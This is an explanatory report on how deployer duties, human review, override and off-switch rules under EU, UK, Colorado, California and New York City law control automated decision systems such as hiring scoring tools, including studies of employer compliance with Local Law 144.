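# How effective are deployer accountability laws and off-switches as controls on automated decision-making?

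## What are deployer duties, human override and off-switches?

An automated decision system is software that makes or helps make decisions about people, including by producing scores, rankings or recommendations. Employers use such systems to sort job applicants, banks to decide on loans, hospitals to rank patients by urgency, insurers to set premiums, and public agencies to pay or refuse benefits. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on people, and the developer, which EU law calls the provider, is the organisation that builds or supplies it. A consequential decision is one with legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the loss of a job or the refusal of a loan.

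*What is ADM?*, draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that a system can fall under the rules without using any artificial intelligence. It says automation makes decisions quicker and more consistent, but warns that an error, such as out-of-date data, can quickly affect large numbers of people. A badly chosen pass mark, for example, affects everyone who applies, not just the applicants one careless manager handles.

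Lawmakers rely on two kinds of control to contain that risk. The first is deployer duties, the legal obligations on the organisation that uses the system. These may require the organisation to tell people about the system, study its likely effects (an impact assessment), test whether results differ by sex or race (a bias audit), or assign competent people to oversee it. The second is people's power to intervene. A person overrides the system by replacing or rejecting its output in one case. An off-switch stops the whole system or one of its uses, and it can be a button, a manager's instruction or a court order.

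### A hiring tool, from developer to applicant

The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* works through a case like this one. A developer sells a retailer a tool that scores job applicants for "fit". The developer builds the scoring model and the screen on which managers read the results. The retailer, as deployer, chooses the traits it wants and a minimum pass mark. Each applicant takes a personality test, plays a skills game or answers a chatbot's questions, and the tool turns the results into a single score. Applicants below the pass mark get a pre-written rejection email, and the tool ranks the rest. Managers invite the highest scorers to interview and reject the others by hand, without considering every application.

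Filling one vacancy therefore involves several decisions, with different amounts of human input. The emailed rejections are solely automated. The ICO treats the rejections sent by hand as solely automated too, because the manager who sends them hasn't weighed the applications. Only the choice among the people who reach a face-to-face interview is not solely automated.

The controls apply at different points in this chain. The developer can show the applicant's answers beside her score and build in a way to reverse a rejection or halt the tool. The deployer's duties apply before launch and throughout use, when it sets the pass mark, informs applicants, checks the results for bias, and chooses and trains reviewers. To override a score, a reviewer needs time between the score and the rejection, and the instant email leaves none. An off-switch stops the whole tool.

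Job applicants have the least control over automated hiring decisions. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) sets out their rights when no person took part in the decision. The employer must tell applicants that it uses automation, and they may contest the result and ask for a person to review it. They can't stop the system themselves, and by the time they contest a result, other applicants have already moved ahead of them.

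### Approving and monitoring

Lawyers and computer scientists often describe any human presence in such a process as a "human in the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the phrase conflates two roles, and that one can tell them apart by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the process produces no decision, the role is constitutive, which they compare to a gate. If it produces one anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the role is corrective, which they compare to a switch.

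An employer has a gate if each rejection waits for a manager's approval, and a switch if rejections go out after two days unless a manager objects. The two might look almost identical on the manager's screen. A well-known scale of automation from 2000 places them one step apart, with the computer waiting for approval at level 5 and allowing a limited time for a veto at level 6. Baum and Laux object that this small step obscures a difference in kind. If the manager is inattentive, a gate delays rejections, whereas a switch lets every error through.

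Corrective involvement need not happen while a decision is being made. Someone may read the logs each week and adjust the tool for later applicants, or may set limits in advance, as the employer does with its pass mark. Neither can correct the decision on a particular applicant. Baum and Laux count advance limits as involvement only where people can review the results and revise the limits; otherwise the pass mark is just part of the design. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* takes a similar position on the law, holding that managers do not take part in a scoring model's decisions merely by configuring it.

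A gate, which lets no decision out without a person's approval, is not necessarily the safer arrangement, because the person can click with little thought. The ICO describes a manager who sees every applicant marked red, amber or green, along with each applicant's full answers. He has been trained to review them all, but in practice he starts with the green ones, may look at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before he rejects them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to make each one.

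The manager exercises no judgement when he clicks, because he would have clicked the same way whatever the red applicants had written. Without him, the same people would be rejected slightly sooner. He doesn't provide oversight either. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared to monitor the system and placed to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. The manager is part of the process he is supposed to check. He also deals with applicants one at a time, so he may never see a pattern across hundreds of them, such as the tool marking people down for career breaks.

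Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, arrive at the same weakness through computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can and cannot work out. They model the human as an "oracle" that the machine consults, and they sort arrangements by how much the consultation can change:

- In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the machine finish or halt it.
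- In an endpoint action, the machine hands over once, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output. A manager who picks one name from a shortlist is in this position.
- In an involved interaction, machine and person pass the work back and forth, and the person's answers can alter the result at many points.

A compulsory "approve" button is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense but only trivial monitoring in this one, because a process can require a person's approval and still give them almost no influence over it. Chiodo and colleagues think trivial monitoring is especially prone to fatigue, to a lack of courage or perceived authority, and to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. They also warn that the person may become a "moral crumple zone", a term from Elish (2019) for someone who takes the blame while a faulty system stays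 in use.

The ICO counts human involvement as real only if a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. California's privacy regulator has drafted a similar test, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. Under both tests, a decision with real human involvement falls outside the rules on automated decisions, so a deployer has an incentive to describe merely clicking "approve" as a review.

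Good oversight usually takes more than one person. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which designated people monitor a system and intervene when its risks require it. They distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of results in bulk, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual obligations. At the retailer, a manager might correct one score, an analyst might compare months of rejections and have the developer retrain the model, and a compliance officer might insist that this happens. Baum and Laux recommend the same layering when the manager who must approve each decision is also the only plausible person to monitor the tool, because someone less involved in the daily decisions can view it with more distance.

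### Overriding, suspending and withdrawing

"Stopping the system" can mean three acts with very different reach, and much confusion about off-switches comes from treating them as one.

| Act | At the retailer | Who can do it | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding one output | A manager interviews an applicant whom the tool marked red | A reviewer with authority over that case | Every other score, and the fault behind this one |
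| Suspending the system | The employer stops using the tool while it investigates | The deployer; the developer, if it can disable the tool remotely; a regulator or court with the power to order it | Rejections already sent; the tool may return |
| Withdrawing the system for good | The employer drops the tool, or the developer takes it out of service everywhere | The deployer for its own use; the developer for all its customers; a regulator, court or legislature by order or ban | Rejections already sent |

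Someone with the power to do one of these may not have the power to do the others. A store manager who can interview an applicant the tool marked red may have no say in whether the company keeps the tool. The EU AI Act's oversight rule for high-risk systems, published online by the European Commission as *Article 14*, lists the ability to disregard or reverse an output in a particular situation separately from the ability to halt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure.

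Deployers, developers and regulators share responsibility for suspending or withdrawing a system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer with reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and notify the regulator and the developer or distributor. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a developer to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act. The European Commission's *Article 79* allows a regulator that finds a breach to demand similar remedies within at most 15 working days, and to impose its own restrictions if nobody complies. The regulator's procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but deployers' duties in fields such as hiring apply from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

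In ordinary usage, and in the table above, withdrawing a system means ending its use. The European Commission's *Article 3* instead defines "withdrawal" as keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, so a retailer that already had the hiring tool could go on scoring applicants with it. "Recall" in *Article 3* means getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it.

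Article 14 also requires that the system can come to a halt "in a safe state". A safe state is easy to picture for a robot arm, but when a hiring tool halts, applications keep arriving and someone has to decide on them. The deployer therefore needs a fallback process for making those decisions. Without one, the people who control the off-switch have a strong reason not to use it.

### Five conditions for a working control

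A duty, a reviewer or a stop button can exist without helping anyone. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, and that standard suits the other controls too. For a control to help an applicant whom the tool has wrongly marked red, five things have to hold:

1. The law covers the system.
2. Someone notices the fault.
3. That person has the power and a reason to act.
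4. The action changes the outcome.
5. The organisation puts things right for the people it has already harmed.

We assess the evidence on every control against these five conditions, whether it comes from a compliance study, an experiment or a lawsuit. The conditions are hard to meet together. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about a third of cases.

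Employers may not realise that the safeguards for automated decisions apply to them. The ICO spoke to over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and most thought their tools only supported human decisions. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many were likely making solely automated decisions, and so owed applicants more safeguards than they appeared to have in place. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding can't be used to estimate a rate for all employers. However, firms willing to discuss their hiring with a regulator are probably not the most careless.

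Mistakes are hard for both managers and applicants to notice. A manager who barely glances at the red files won't find the good applicant among them. The applicant may not know to look for a mistake, since the ICO found in focus groups that jobseekers don't always know how employers use these tools.

The third condition requires both power and motive because, in practice, an overseer can have one without the other. For example, a manager with hundreds of applications and a vacancy to fill by Friday might have the formal authority to reopen a red file but strong incentives not to. Chiodo and colleagues cite four requirements that Sterz and others set in 2024 for an effective overseer: an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on one's own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight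 of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of a paper by the EU's data protection supervisor, adds that operators should be able to act without fear of repercussions.

Even a prompt intervention can have no effect. Chiodo and colleagues raise the possibility of a machine that operates regardless of the human's answers. In a more ordinary case, a manager might reverse an applicant's rejection after the interview slots have been filled.

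The last condition is separate from the others because an employer that corrects its pass mark in June has done nothing for the people it rejected in May. Some of them may be able to sue. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, treat developers and deployers as distinct targets for the law and note how hard it is to establish causation and divide liability when several parties contributed to the harm. A rejected applicant would face both problems. She would have to show that she lost the job because of the score, when a stronger candidate might have been hired anyway, and the employer and the developer could each blame the other for the score.

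## What does the law require of organisations that use automated decisions?

The main laws on automated decisions differ in which tools they cover. Some cover only software that decides alone. Colorado's law covers any tool whose output carries enough weight in the decision, and the EU AI Act covers any AI system meant for a listed purpose, regardless of how much weight its output carries. The same hiring tool can therefore be covered by one law but not another, and a wrongly rejected applicant can get help only from a law that covers it.

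| Law | What brings a system under it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects that rests solely on automated processing | In force since 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same kind of decision, taken without meaningful human involvement | In force since February 2026 |
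| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 27 | An AI system meant for a high-risk use, such as sorting job applicants | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | A larger business's use of a system in place of human decision-making | Compliance date 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 947 | Sole or primary reliance on a system to discipline or dismiss a worker | Applies from 1 July 2027 |
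| Colorado's SB 26-189 | An output that materially influences a consequential decision | Takes effect 1 January 2027, but a court order limits enforcement |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | An employer's use of AI in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Connecticut's CART Act | Among other things, an employer's formal notice of mass layoffs | First duties since 1 October 2026 |

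### Which systems fall under each law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

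The word "solely" left a loophole. A lender could buy a score from a credit agency and have a clerk sign the refusal. The lender could then argue that a person had made the decision, and the agency could argue that it hadn't made one at all. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A woman who had failed to get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method, but it kept the weightings secret and argued that its customers made the decisions.

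The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that if only the lender's act counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender usually couldn't give one because it doesn't know how the agency calculates the score.

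The judges set no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". A manager who follows a hiring score 99 times in 100 presumably draws strongly on it, but it is unclear whether one who follows it 7 times in 10 does. The case concerned a company that sold credit scores. The reasoning seems to apply to a developer that sells hiring scores, but the court did not rule on that.

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 and lets organisations leave most significant decisions to software, provided they tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Tight restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The ICO's view of the manager who glances at the red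 files and rejects them is based on this definition. SCHUFA does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

California's privacy regulator also chose a trigger close to "solely". Its rules apply when a system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in fields such as jobs, housing and lending. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out the final version of the test that the regulator had earlier drafted. A human reviewer takes the decision out of the rules only if she

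1. knows how to interpret and use the output,
2. analyses it together with any other relevant information, and
3. has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

The rules bind only businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds: roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal data on 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal data. An employer below all three has no obligations under these rules, even if it lets a tool reject every applicant.

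California's legislature was stricter about decisions affecting people who already have a job. SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision. The Act covers most public and private employers but not gig workers, according to a National Law Review article (2026).

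Colorado no longer exempts a system from the law just because a human reviews its output. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers any system whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial (in the statute's term, *de minimis*) factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by narrowing the options. The Act excludes ordinary spreadsheets and tools that only summarise, translate or organise information for a person to read. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) concludes that most hiring tools will be covered even where a person makes the final decision, since an employer would have little reason to use a tool that made no difference.

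Colorado's draft rules of 6 October 2026 would require the deployer to prove that a score was trivial. If the decision-maker saw a score and the decision matched it, the law would presume material influence, as Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) explains. The deployer could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial primary evidence or had the expertise and authority to decide otherwise. Colorado adopted its rules on 19 November. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes the adopted version similarly, saying that a tool may materially influence a decision if the person responsible reviews its output or if it filters what that person sees.

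Colorado's Act has no size threshold, so it covers small firms and charities that California does not. But insurers already subject to a separate state law on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, and most health-care organisations are exempt except as employers. The Act lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, yet Mondaq reports that the state's Department of Law interprets it as not applying to state and local governments. On that interpretation, a person wrongly refused a benefit by a Colorado agency's own software has no rights under the Act.

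The EU AI Act's requirements depend on what a system is for. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes recruitment, dismissal, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, and eligibility for essential public benefits. A developer can avoid the high-risk label if its system only does narrow or preparatory work and does not materially influence decisions, unless the system profiles people. A tool that scores applicants on their traits profiles them, so it stays high-risk even if managers barely look at the score. The Act covers only AI, so a points formula whose rules people wrote entirely by hand would fall outside it but still be subject to the GDPR.

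Illinois law applies to employers in a similarly broad range of cases. Since January 2026, they have had to give notice when they use AI in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and they may not use it in a way that has a discriminatory effect. The part of Connecticut's CART Act already in force is narrower. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that employers there must state in their formal layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI.

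### What a covered organisation must do

California requires the fullest notice before a decision. The business must give it by the time it collects the data, and must describe the person's rights, the kinds of data that affect the output, the human's role, and how the business decides about people who opt out. Colorado requires the deployer only to disclose that it uses a system and explain how to learn more, which it can do through a prominent link or posting. The AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It will also require deployers to tell people when such a system makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

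The GDPR requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it begins a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people on which it bases significant decisions. Unlike Article 22, this duty is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it can cover a score that a manager carefully weighs. Article 27 of the AI Act adds an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, which must identify who could suffer harm, who will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. This second duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance, but not to an ordinary retailer with a hiring tool.

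California's risk-assessment duty is already in effect, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), whereas Colorado's Act has no such duty. These laws also don't require a published bias audit, which New York City's Local Law 144 requires of some employers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, removes one obstacle to testing. Checking a tool for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity, which privacy law protects, and the amendment lets deployers use such data for this purpose where strictly necessary.

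**Oversight.** The AI Act requires continuing human oversight of high-risk systems. Besides the override and stop functions, Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits and stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the systems perform. Under the GDPR and British and Californian law, by contrast, human involvement is mostly a way for organisations to avoid the rules on automated decisions.

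SB 947 falls between the two because it requires a person to corroborate a dismissal but lets them use the same data that the system used. This is a weak check if the data are wrong, since a manager who compares a low productivity score with the faulty timesheets behind it will find that they agree. None of these statutes sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload for reviewers. The EU has also softened its general training duty. Deployers previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

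A Colorado deployer that turns someone down must describe the decision and the system's part in it, in plain language, within 30 days. On request, it must also name the system and its developer and list the types and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer has supplied that information. It is less clear whether the deployer must tell the person why they were turned down. According to Mondaq (2026), the August draft rules required every notice to include the "principal reasons" for the decision. The October draft dropped this as a separate requirement, although the phrase still appeared in some of its examples.

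California law lets people see the specific output and learn how the system used their data to produce it. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a person may demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

Article 86 of the AI Act would go further, because it covers decisions that a person made on the basis of a high-risk system's output. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision could ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. However, the start date is uncertain. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* describes a postponement of the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in another chapter, whose original date was August 2026, but it applies only to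 high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. It would be unwise to count on the right before December 2027.

Where Article 22 permits an automated decision because of a contract or consent, the person may obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. California requires businesses to offer either a way to opt out beforehand or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan explains that an employer need not offer either when hiring if it uses the system only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

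Colorado requires the person reviewing an automated decision to be trained, have authority to override the decision, understand the main factors behind the output, consider the primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". But the deployer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the adopted rules, a company that refuses a review as commercially unreasonable must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The relevant factors include the harm to the person, the cost of review and the availability of qualified staff.

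The October draft presumed that review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as food, shelter or required medical care. Few job rejections would qualify. Under the draft's timetable, an applicant who receives an explanation on day 30 and asks for a review the same day might wait until day 75 for an answer, by which time the employer has probably hired someone else. A National Law Review comparison of Colorado's two Acts (2026) gives a filled vacancy as an example of when an employer could decline to reconsider.

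She may also ask the employer to correct inaccurate personal data, such as the dates of her last job. The statute excludes opinions, predictions and scores, so she has no right to have her score corrected.

Colorado requires deployers to keep enough records to show that they complied with the law, and to keep them for three years after a decision. These records may include the version of the system they used. The AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. California's employment-discrimination rules require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. If an applicant learns of a pattern in decisions a year after her own, a deployer that kept its logs only for the AI Act's minimum may have none left to reconstruct her score.

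### One hiring score, used in three ways

Suppose a large retailer has vacancies in all these places and uses a machine-learning tool to score applicants from 0 to 100. In one store, the tool emails a rejection to everyone below 60, and nobody reads the applications. In a second, a manager reads every application alongside its score and is free to disagree, but follows the score nine times in ten. In a third, the manager interviews everyone, checks references, and glances at the score before choosing.

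| Law | Sole basis | Main factor | Minor factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Applies | Probably applies after SCHUFA | Does not apply |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Applies | Does not apply if the manager's involvement is meaningful | Does not apply |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| California's privacy rules | Apply | Do not apply if the manager passes the three-part test | Do not apply |
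| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Applies | Applies | May apply unless the employer shows that the score was trivial |
| Illinois's notice duty | Applies | Applies | Applies |

SB 947 is not in the table because it does not cover hiring. If the retailer used a similar score to choose whom to dismiss in California, the first store's practice would be illegal, the second's would require corroboration and a notice to the worker, and the third's would fall outside the Act. Connecticut's layoff disclosure does not apply to hiring. Ordinary discrimination law applies in every store, however much weight the store gives the score.

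The laws diverge most over the second store, where the facts are also hardest to establish. The manager follows the score nine times in ten, but an investigator can't tell from that rate alone whether she defers to the score or the tool is good and she independently agrees with it. The investigator would also need to know how long she spent on each file, what she read, and what she did when the score was plainly wrong.

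Colorado's presumption is most striking in the third store. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes an example from the October draft in which a manager interviews every candidate for promotion and reviews their files. The law would still presume that the tool's score influenced her decision. The retailer could avoid the presumption most simply by not showing her the score. That would be good if the score added nothing, but bad if it corrected her biases.

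An applicant's legal protection doesn't closely match how much of the decision the machine made. If the tool rejects an applicant outright in California, they might have neither an opt-out nor an appeal, because of the exception for hiring. A rejected applicant in Colorado might be entitled to an explanation, and to a review where that is commercially reasonable, even if a careful manager made the decision after only glancing at a score.

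### The dispute over narrower laws

In 2026, the EU and Colorado both pulled back from duties that deployers would have had to meet before any decision went wrong. The EU's duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them by 16 months. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In the amending regulation, EU lawmakers explained that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. They also wrote that they did not mean to reduce the level of protection. That is a fair description of the final rules, but people who apply for jobs during the delay will not have the new safeguards.

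Colorado repealed its 2024 Act, SB 24-205, before it took effect. The start date had already been postponed to 30 June 2026 when lawmakers introduced a replacement on 1 May, which the governor signed on 14 May. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the new Act drops the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, mandatory risk-management programmes for deployers, and annual impact assessments. The 2024 Act required human review where technically feasible, unless it was against the consumer's interest, while the new Act requires it where commercially reasonable. The National Law Review's comparison of the two Acts describes the change as a shift from compliance built around the system to accountability built around the decision.

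Businesses had argued that the original Act would be expensive and its demands uncertain. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports concern in the technology industry that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. An employer could not easily know in advance whether it had taken "reasonable care", although meeting the Act's other duties created a presumption that it had. A small firm that buys a hiring tool and can't inspect the model might well spend a lot on an annual assessment that only repeats what the developer says about it.

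Some businesses think even the replacement Act goes too far. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to narrow the presumption of material influence and to give firms at least twelve months after the final rules. He also objected that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs, which is a reasonable complaint about rules adopted six weeks before the law takes effect. However, anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposal's publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Without figures, it is hard to say how heavy the burden is under either Act.

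The main argument against the replacement is that it leaves rejected applicants to find faults. Suppose the tool marks people down for career breaks. The 2024 Act would have required the retailer to look for such effects every year. The retailer can now wait until rejected applicants ask questions, and each of them sees only her own case. One who asks for a review might get a fair hearing without anyone checking the scores of the other 500. The consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay pressed for stronger rules at the October hearing stage.

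The National Law Review's comparison suggests that patterns across decisions may become easier to prove under existing discrimination law, because deployers must now explain individual decisions and keep records of them. But somebody would have to collect many explanations and bring a case, and Colorado's new Act gives individuals no right to sue over a missing notice or a refused review. On balance, cost is a better argument for lighter duties on small firms than for the law Colorado passed. The 2024 Act already exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its heaviest duties. The new Act removes those duties for the largest employers too, while its notice and review duties apply to firms of any size.

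Only the attorney general can enforce the requirements that remain. Until 2030, he must generally give a deployer 60 days to cure a violation before suing, if he thinks a cure is possible, but he can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. A late notice can count as a cure even if it reaches the applicant after the job has been filled. The Colorado General Assembly appropriated $46,190 for the new work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would take two-fifths of one full-time post.

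Even that work can't begin yet. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 Act on free-speech and other constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined on its side. The attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) extended the pause to any replacement law passed in the same session. He may not even investigate violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make that request. Counted from 19 November, that period ends on 17 December, although Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) cautions that xAI may not file at all.

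The order as it stands permanently bars enforcement against violations that happen before the court rules. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* interprets it the same way. For example, if a Colorado employer rejects someone in January 2027 without the required notice, and the court has not ruled by then, the attorney general can never pursue that violation, even if the state later wins.

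## Do employers comply when they decide whether the law applies?

Colorado's law has not taken effect yet, but New York City's law on automated hiring, Local Law 144, has been in operation since July 2023. Researchers have studied it more closely than any other law on deployers and found that few employers publish what it requires. They can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software.

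### What Local Law 144 requires

The city passed the law in late 2021, after earlier and troubled attempts to make its own use of algorithms more transparent. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, an employer that uses such a tool must

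- have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity,
- post a summary of the latest results on its website, and
- tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process. But the employer doesn't have to grant the request unless another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). Most job seekers can therefore be sure of avoiding the tool only by not applying.

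The developer usually trains and maintains the model but has no duties under the law. The employer typically leases the tool, and neither the employer nor its auditor normally has direct access to the model's workings or training data.

The city's rules cover a tool only if it uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simplified output, such as a score or ranking, and the employer does one of three things with that output:

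1. relies on it alone,
2. gives it more weight than any other criterion, or
3. uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Under the second test, a small change in weighting can decide whether the law applies. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and references 20% is not covered. If it moves one percentage point from the interview to the score, it is covered. Two employers can therefore use the same tool on similar applicants, and only one will have to get it audited. Colorado's test would probably cover both, since a score with 40% of the weight is not trivial.

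Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, but note that the law leaves unclear whether violations are counted by tool, applicant or job posting. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) also allows the city's lawyers to ask a court to order compliance. It gives applicants no right to sue over a missing audit or notice, but preserves any rights they have under other laws.

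Local Law 144 does not require employers to change anything in response to an audit's results, according to city guidance reported in Mondaq's *New York City Releases New Guidance* (2023). An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can keep using it without breaching the law, provided it publishes the figure. The theory is that publicity will lead applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to look for fairer ones, while ordinary discrimination law will deal with the worst cases.

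### The search for audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job-seeker would. The researchers had drawn 391 employers at random from a list made up largely of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' finds and emailed employers to ask about anything they had missed.

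Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report (5%) and 13 had posted a notice (3%). Eleven had posted both. The rates were similar among the 267 employers with a vacancy in the city at the time, of which 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

Even the documents that existed were hard to find. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. Fewer than a third of the documents they took for audit reports actually were. Some apparent notices stated that the employer did not use automated tools.

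This count probably misses some compliance. The students did not apply for the jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Firms that recruit from Cornell tend to offer professional jobs, and employers filling hourly jobs in shops or warehouses may behave differently.

A longer search found more audits, but they were still rare. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours trying to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten firms, had published one. An industry report found that over 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, but some of that software may not do anything the law covers.

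### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why an outsider might find no audit or notice, and only some of them involve a violation, so we can't conclude that 95% of the employers in the Cornell study broke the law.

| Why an outsider finds nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It has judged that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it has judged wrongly |
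| It uses a tool and has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit and has decided to keep it private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends its notices by email or post | Not as far as the notice goes |
| It has put the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, since it must post the audit conspicuously |

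They call this situation null compliance, a term that describes what the public knows rather than what the employer has done. Each employer either complies or doesn't, but outsiders can't tell which, so they can't turn the 5% figure into a compliance rate without knowing how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If only 20 did, 18 audits would mean 90% compliance. If 200 did, it would be 9%.

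Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some were surely right, but nobody checked. British employers told the ICO that their tools merely supported human decisions, which suggests that firms are poor judges of whether such laws apply to them. Publishing an audit doesn't prove that the law applies, since one employer posted an audit beneath a long disclaimer arguing that its tool fell outside the law.

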